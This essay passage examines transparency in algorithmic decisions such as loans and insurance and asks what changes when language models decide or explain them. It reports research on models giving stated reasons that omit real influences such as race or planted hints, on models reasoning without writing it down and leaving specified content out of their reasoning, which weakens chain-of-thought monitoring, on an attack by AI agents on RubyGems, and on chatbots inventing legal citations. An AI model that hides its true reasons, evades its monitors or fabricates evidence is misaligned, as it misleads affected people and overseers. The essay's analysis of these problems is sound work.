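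3. The applicant checks the proof with software that the lender does not control. If a dispute follows, a court can order the lender to open the envelope, and can confirm that the rule inside is the one it used.

CK, who received a very good credit score after a refusal, could have used such a proof to check whether the score and the refusal came from the same rule. But the proof shows only that the lender applied its rule consistently. The lender could still produce a valid proof if its rule favoured paid email addresses, or if it calculated correctly from a debt that was recorded wrongly. The applicant would still need to see her data, and someone would still have to judge the rule.

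### Can transparency damage judgement?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, gives a reason for limiting transparency that applies even if nobody cheats and no company has a secret to protect. Nguyen builds on lectures from 2002 in which Onora O'Neill warned that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth". The argument is roughly this:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
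2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the experts' actual reasons.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

A skilled paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is ill, from its colour, movement and eye contact, but be unable to explain her reasoning to a layperson. If she is allowed to act only on reasons she can write down, she cannot use part of her skill.

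Nguyen describes three degrees of distortion. Experts may invent acceptable reasons for what they were going to do anyway, avoid actions they can't justify publicly, or adopt the public measure as their own goal. American politicians once criticised the National Endowment for the Arts, a public funding body, because plays it had supported earned little at the box office. The endowment could hardly have invented better sales, since the figures were public, but it could have ruled out plays that were unlikely to sell and chosen among the rest on artistic merit. At worst, it would have begun choosing plays for their expected sales.

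Something similar happened when the website Charity Navigator ranked charities largely by how little they spent on administration. Some charities cut so many staff to improve their scores that they became less effective. These institutions were gaming the public's measure, as the applicants in the loan example gamed the lender's.

Outsiders often can't tell an expert's subtle judgement from favouritism, and Nguyen thinks close scrutiny is justified when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. Nguyen also considers transparency particularly justified for COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its developers had to decide whether to consider people's social and economic circumstances, which would improve the predictions but could lead to longer sentences for poorer people. Machine learning experts have no special expertise in judging whether that is fair.

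Nguyen's examples mostly concern crude public scores, but the argument also applies to a refused applicant who wants reasons for one decision, because Nguyen regards a demand for the reasons behind particular actions as even more intrusive than a demand for good results. The argument has less force for a credit model, which works from recorded data and has no intuition to lose, than for a caseworker who senses that a family needs more help than the formula allows and who might follow the formula because it is easier to defend. But unrecorded judgement can also do terrible harm, as it did to the Dutch parents whom the tax office labelled malicious.

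Expert reviewers could examine a caseworker's decisions without reducing them to a score. Nguyen objects that the public would then have the same problem with the reviewers, because it must decide whether to trust people who may hope to work for the companies they regulate. That is a good reason to choose reviewers carefully, but their review can still be useful because they may catch mistakes that the caseworker missed.

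### Explanations that leave the secret in place

An institution can also explain a decision while withholding everything others would need to check the explanation. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) distinguish disclosure, which lets outsiders examine documents, data or code themselves, from communication, in which an institution describes what it keeps hidden. They argue that enthusiasm for explainable AI has encouraged people to accept communication in place of disclosure. A company can choose among explanation methods that only approximate its model and may identify different factors behind the same decision. Once it has given an explanation, its refusal to disclose the model may seem more reasonable.

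Busuioc and colleagues found this pattern in the draft of the EU's AI Act. Developers would have to give deployers instructions for interpreting a high-risk system's output, but could do so without revealing much about how the system worked. Supervisory authorities could demand the source code when they needed it, but would have to protect trade secrets, so they could do little to alert parliaments, journalists or other watchdogs. The draft gave people affected by a system no right to information about it and no way to complain to those authorities.

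Article 85 of the final act, adopted in 2024, allows such complaints, and Article 86 adds the right to an explanation. But Article 86 does not entitle people to the material they would need to check what the deployer tells them, and Article 78 still binds authorities to confidentiality, so the central criticism still applies.

The agency using an algorithm may know as little about it as the public does. Busuioc and colleagues cite the Netherlands Court of Audit, which found that ministries knew little about the algorithms outside suppliers managed for them, and that a minister asked about the quality of such an algorithm would refer to the supplier. They argue that governments should buy only from suppliers who give up secrecy, or build their own systems. They also point out that simpler models often perform as well as opaque ones, for instance in criminal justice, so agencies have less excuse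 for using a model they can't inspect.

Few applicants could do much with source code. Busuioc and colleagues accept this, and rely on journalists, researchers and campaigners to examine it and publicise any problems. Disclosing the code would help the public discover that a lender favours applicants with paid email addresses, but an applicant with a debt wrongly recorded on her file would still need an explanation of her own refusal. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that showing people the factors behind an algorithm's output can itself be manipulative. A lender might, for example, give only true reasons but choose the ones most likely to discourage an appeal.

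### The institution's own motives

The institution that warns against disclosure usually benefits from secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose effort it can't easily observe. They regard the public as the principal, and agencies, lenders and employers as its agents when they make decisions that affect people's rights.

An agent's interests can distort a system's design as well as its disclosure. The lender with the email rule notices every default, but it never sees the repayments that the 560 wrongly refused applicants would have made, so it has more reason to prevent bad loans than bad refusals. An official who releases a defendant may face public anger if the defendant reoffends, while hardly anyone notices an unnecessary detention. The same institution decides what to reveal about these errors. Disclosure could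 expose it to lawsuits or embarrassment, while most of the benefits would go to other people, so it is likely to exaggerate the dangers.

Cofone and Strandburg would start by requiring institutions to publish their error rates, broken down by type of error and by social group. Applicants couldn't use these figures to game the system, and competitors couldn't use them to copy its formula. If a system made far more errors of one type, or about one group, the law would presume that the institution should disclose more unless it could justify further secrecy.

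The proposal is hard to carry out because a lender doesn't know which of the people it refused would have repaid. Parole boards have the same problem, since only prisoners they release can be rearrested. To measure its mistaken refusals directly, the lender would have to approve a random sample of people it would normally refuse, and accept some losses.

Lenders could also object that they work for their shareholders, not the public. Cofone and Strandburg answer that private companies already have duties to the public under laws such as those against discrimination, though they acknowledge that people disagree about how far such duties should extend. A company that wants to hide its errors may still be right that people would game its model, but its motive is a good reason to make it prove this to someone else. The Dutch tax office would have struggled to prove this about its model's use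 of citizenship, since hardly anyone would change nationality to get a childcare benefit.

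## What changes when a language model makes or explains the decision?

The lender in the earlier examples used a scoring model, which turned a fixed set of figures into an estimate. The lender could instead give the whole application to a language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict which word comes next. It might add an instruction such as "Approve applicants who are likely to repay, and explain your decision". A language model can also write the letter for a decision that a scoring model or a loan officer made.

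A language model has no fixed list of inputs. It might process the form, three months of bank statements and a covering letter, and anything about them could affect the result, including a surname, a spelling mistake or the order of the documents. The lender therefore can't give the applicant a complete list of what counted. The lender's instruction to the model is in ordinary English, so she could read it and object to it far more easily than to a table of weights. But the instruction only partly determines the outcome, because how the model applies "likely to repay" depends on its training.

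The same application can also get different answers. At each step the model gives every possible next word a score z, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a word at random according to those probabilities:

P(word i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Suppose the only candidates are "approve", with a score of 2.00, and "refuse", with 1.15. At a temperature of 1, the model approves the application 70% of the time. At 0.5 it approves 85% of the time, and near 0 it almost always approves.

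If a model approves the same application in 70% of runs, two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A lender that runs the model once could therefore refuse an applicant whom it would probably approve on a second run. This is similar to the case of the loan applicant whom 41 out of 100 equally good models would have approved, but here the lender can check by running the same model again instead of training new ones, provided the developer hasn't replaced it.

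### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the output. A language model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by predicting words, so the explanation usually sounds plausible whether or not it is faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by changing something in the input, seeing whether the answer changes, and then checking whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

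In one test, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave models two versions of an ambiguous story, with the races of its two people swapped. The models sometimes gave the stereotyped answer both times, but they cited a different detail of the story each time as the reason and hardly ever mentioned race.

Anthropic later tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Both models are well out of date,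 and following a hint takes so little work that a model hardly needs to write about it, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems making harder decisions.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on hiring decisions, using CVs that differed in the candidate's apparent race and sex. When the researchers added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning mentioned neither characteristic, so a rejected white man who read it would have found only ordinary remarks about his experience.

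*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between why a model gave an answer and which steps it took to get there, both of which an observer might want to learn from the model's written reasoning. A model could correctly describe how it compared an applicant's debts with her income but leave out that her surname also affected the result. Someone who wants to contest a decision mostly needs to know why the model made it.

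Language models and people can both give reasons that had little to do with their decisions. A model is easier to test for this, because a tester can give it the same loan application twenty times with one detail changed and no memory carried over between runs, whereas a loan officer would remember the earlier versions. This advantage depends on someone outside the lender being able to get the test done.

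### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

Researchers continued to value visible reasoning, often called a chain of thought, because models seemed to need it for hard problems. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out forty steps, the text is at least part of how it reached the answer. Developers use this text for oversight. A second AI system often checks an agent's actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble, as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. That report is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this kind of monitoring a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their choices would affect it.

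For a while the evidence was fairly reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that most leading models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable" and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain.

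By the end of the year, models could do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student who is good at competition mathematics about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

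A separate test with a wider range of tasks gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the tasks Astra completes 50% of the time without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about half an hour by the end of the decade.

The change appears to be a by-product of making models more capable. OpenAI did not intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models can do more without writing out their reasoning as they get better at predicting text in the first stage of training. Some changes to their architecture have the same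 effect. Later training by trial and reward, and training on text written by other models, can give them more control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

These studies did not test loan applications. But a model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing anything down can presumably check an applicant's income against her debts the same way, since that takes a loan officer only minutes. If the model writes reasons for a refusal, it may not have needed them to reach the decision, so there is less cause to assume that they describe how it decided.

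The lender may not see the model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared suppliers' documentation and found that OpenAI gave its customers summaries of its models' reasoning but withheld the full text, and that some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. A language model could therefore write a refusal letter by paraphrasing a summary of reasoning that was already incomplete.

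### What a refused applicant can do with such a letter

The loan applicant can still check the facts in a model-written letter, such as the £9,000 of debt, and any mistake in them is worth correcting whether or not the debts caused the refusal. She has much less reason to rely on the letter's account of what mattered most. If it gives her short time in her job as the main reason, she would need better evidence to justify waiting a year for that to improve.

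Repeated runs can supply that evidence. Suppose the lender runs her application 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the debt corrected to £4,000. The model approves 6 of the first 20 and 17 of the second. If the debt made no difference, a gap that large would appear in only about one in 1,000 such tests, so the debt almost certainly mattered, regardless of the model's written explanation. One run of each version would prove little, because the answer can change between runs of the same application. Freiesleben and colleagues recommended this kind of what-if access for scoring models, but without the repeated runs.

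Lenders have a legal reason to run such tests before sending letters, because the American rules on refusal notices and the European judgment in CK's case both require an account of what actually happened. A lender that copies a model's stated reasons into a letter without testing them has no good basis for believing it has complied. It could instead have an officer decide the case afresh and write a justification from the file, as Górski proposes for decisions in general, but that would work only if the officer did more than edit the model's text.

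### How much developers reveal

Most deployers rent a language model from the company that developed it, so they can tell applicants only as much about it as that company reveals. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, the model itself and its effects after release. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall reflects stricter indicators, but companies also cooperated less. Of those the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

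Six of the 13 developers, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and design. Developers that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open, so a lender that cares about openness has some choice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the accompanying paper, suggests that the largest companies try to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

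California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments and any outside evaluations (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). They can remove trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the original for five years (JD Supra, *California SB 53*).

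The more sensitive information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office will publish anonymised totals from 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). Developers also send the office assessments of catastrophic risk, by default every three months (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

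In SB 53's first year, the public has received documents that companies write about themselves, but no official account of what went wrong. This matters because there were plenty of incidents in 2026. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May, which independent researchers discovered only months later. SB 53 gives outsiders no way to find out whether the company had reported the attack to the state, or whether the law required it to. Companies do sometimes publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI stated in its safety documentation that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, and included AISI's review confirming this, but it was already publishing such documents before SB 53 existed.

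Outside reviewers can sometimes see more than the public can. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had no way of knowing this and would have formed a better opinion of the company's safeguards.

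Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review and made no redactions. It has since given six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in the Japanese press. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected the conclusions. This arrangement is a sensible compromise for any confidential audit, including one of a lender.

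Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that such reviews can yet serve as audits, because companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute. All this scrutiny also concerns catastrophes, so the loan applicant couldn't learn from SB 53 or METR's reviews whether the model behind her refusal gives true reasons. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) comes closer to meeting her need. It divides monitoring through written reasoning into a chain of five conditions and proposes that developers report an indicator for each. A lender could use these indicators to decide how far to rely on what a model writes, though the proposal is aimed at people who monitor AI systems.

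### Help with reading and appealing

People affected by a decision can also use language models. An applicant can paste a refusal letter into a chatbot and ask what it means, which figures to check and how to reply. The chatbot can provide some of the help that Vredenburgh wanted free advocates to give, at any hour and at almost no cost.

Some evidence on how well models put institutional documents into plain language comes from medicine. *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language and Format* (Zaretsky et al., 2024) reports that a model's rewrites of 50 hospital discharge summaries lowered the reading level from that of a 16-year-old to that of an 11-year-old. But doctors raised safety concerns in 18 of their 100 reviews, mostly because the model had left something out and sometimes because it had made something up. Newer models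 probably make fewer such mistakes, but a missing appeal deadline would still be serious, so people should check dates and amounts against the original letter.

Models can find errors in a file too, if they have access to it. In a widely reported 2025 case, an American family used Claude to examine a hospital bill of about $195,000 for a relative's last hours. Claude found that the hospital had charged for a procedure and again for its components, and the family negotiated the bill down to $33,000. One success is weak evidence, since cases where a chatbot finds nothing rarely make the news. A chatbot couldn't have helped Carmen Arroyo find the mistake in her son's criminal records check, because CoreLogic had withheld the record.

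The best evidence on results comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes them to the companies concerned. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin analysed more than a million complaints from 2015 to 2024. People who had probably used a language model were more likely to get money back or some other relief. These people might also have had other advantages, so the study included experiments, which supported the view that clearer and more persuasive writing made the difference. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that models had helped write about 18% of the text in these complaints by late 2024, and slightly more in areas with less formal education, so the tools seem to reach people who need them.

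Health insurance has more room for improvement because so few people appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44% of the denials they reconsidered. Medicare Advantage plans are private and mostly cover older people. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of these plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 82% of the refusals appealed. Appealed cases may be stronger than average, but many people who didn't appeal would probably have won.

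Several companies and charities now draft these appeals with AI. One company, Claimable, has reported a success rate of around 80%. That is far above the marketplace rate but about the same as the Medicare Advantage rate, so without a comparison group it doesn't show that the software writes better appeals than people do. If the software helps, it may be mostly by persuading more people to appeal. A randomised trial could test whether the software helps by offering it to half of a group of people with recent denials and counting how many in each half get their treatment.

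### When both sides automate

Institutions use the same technology. In a 2025 survey by American insurance regulators, 84% of health insurers said they used AI for some purpose, and *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) describes patients using AI tools to fight insurers that use AI themselves. In Britain, a service called Objector sells AI-written objections to building projects for £45, while the government's Consult tool sorts the public's responses to consultations by theme. Objector's letters don't necessarily go through Consult, but a council facing hundreds of machine-written objections would have an obvious use for a similar tool.

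Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests and 1,000 people appeal. At half an hour each, its staff need 500 hours to review the appeals. If free software raises appeals to 6,000, they need 3,000 hours. The insurer could hire more reviewers, or deny fewer valid requests, which is what patients would want. Having a model reject most appeals would be cheaper, and each patient would get a fluent letter that may not give the real reasons.

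A legal requirement for human review doesn't entirely prevent this. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an automated system to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Colorado's new law requires deployers to offer human review only where it is commercially reasonable, and a company could argue that thousands of machine-written requests make it unreasonable.

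When AI makes appeals easy to write, reviewers may also find it harder to pick out the strong ones. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied an online marketplace for freelance work where a carefully tailored application used to be a sign of a good worker. They estimate that when AI makes such applications easy for everyone to write, employers hire the most able workers 19% less often and the least able 14% more often. This is less of a problem for appeals that rest on evidence a chatbot can't produce, such as a doctor's records or a letter confirming that a loan has been repaid. But chatbots do invent evidence. By late 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued more than 500 court cases in which people had relied on material invented by AI, often false citations, and many of those people had no lawyer to check it.
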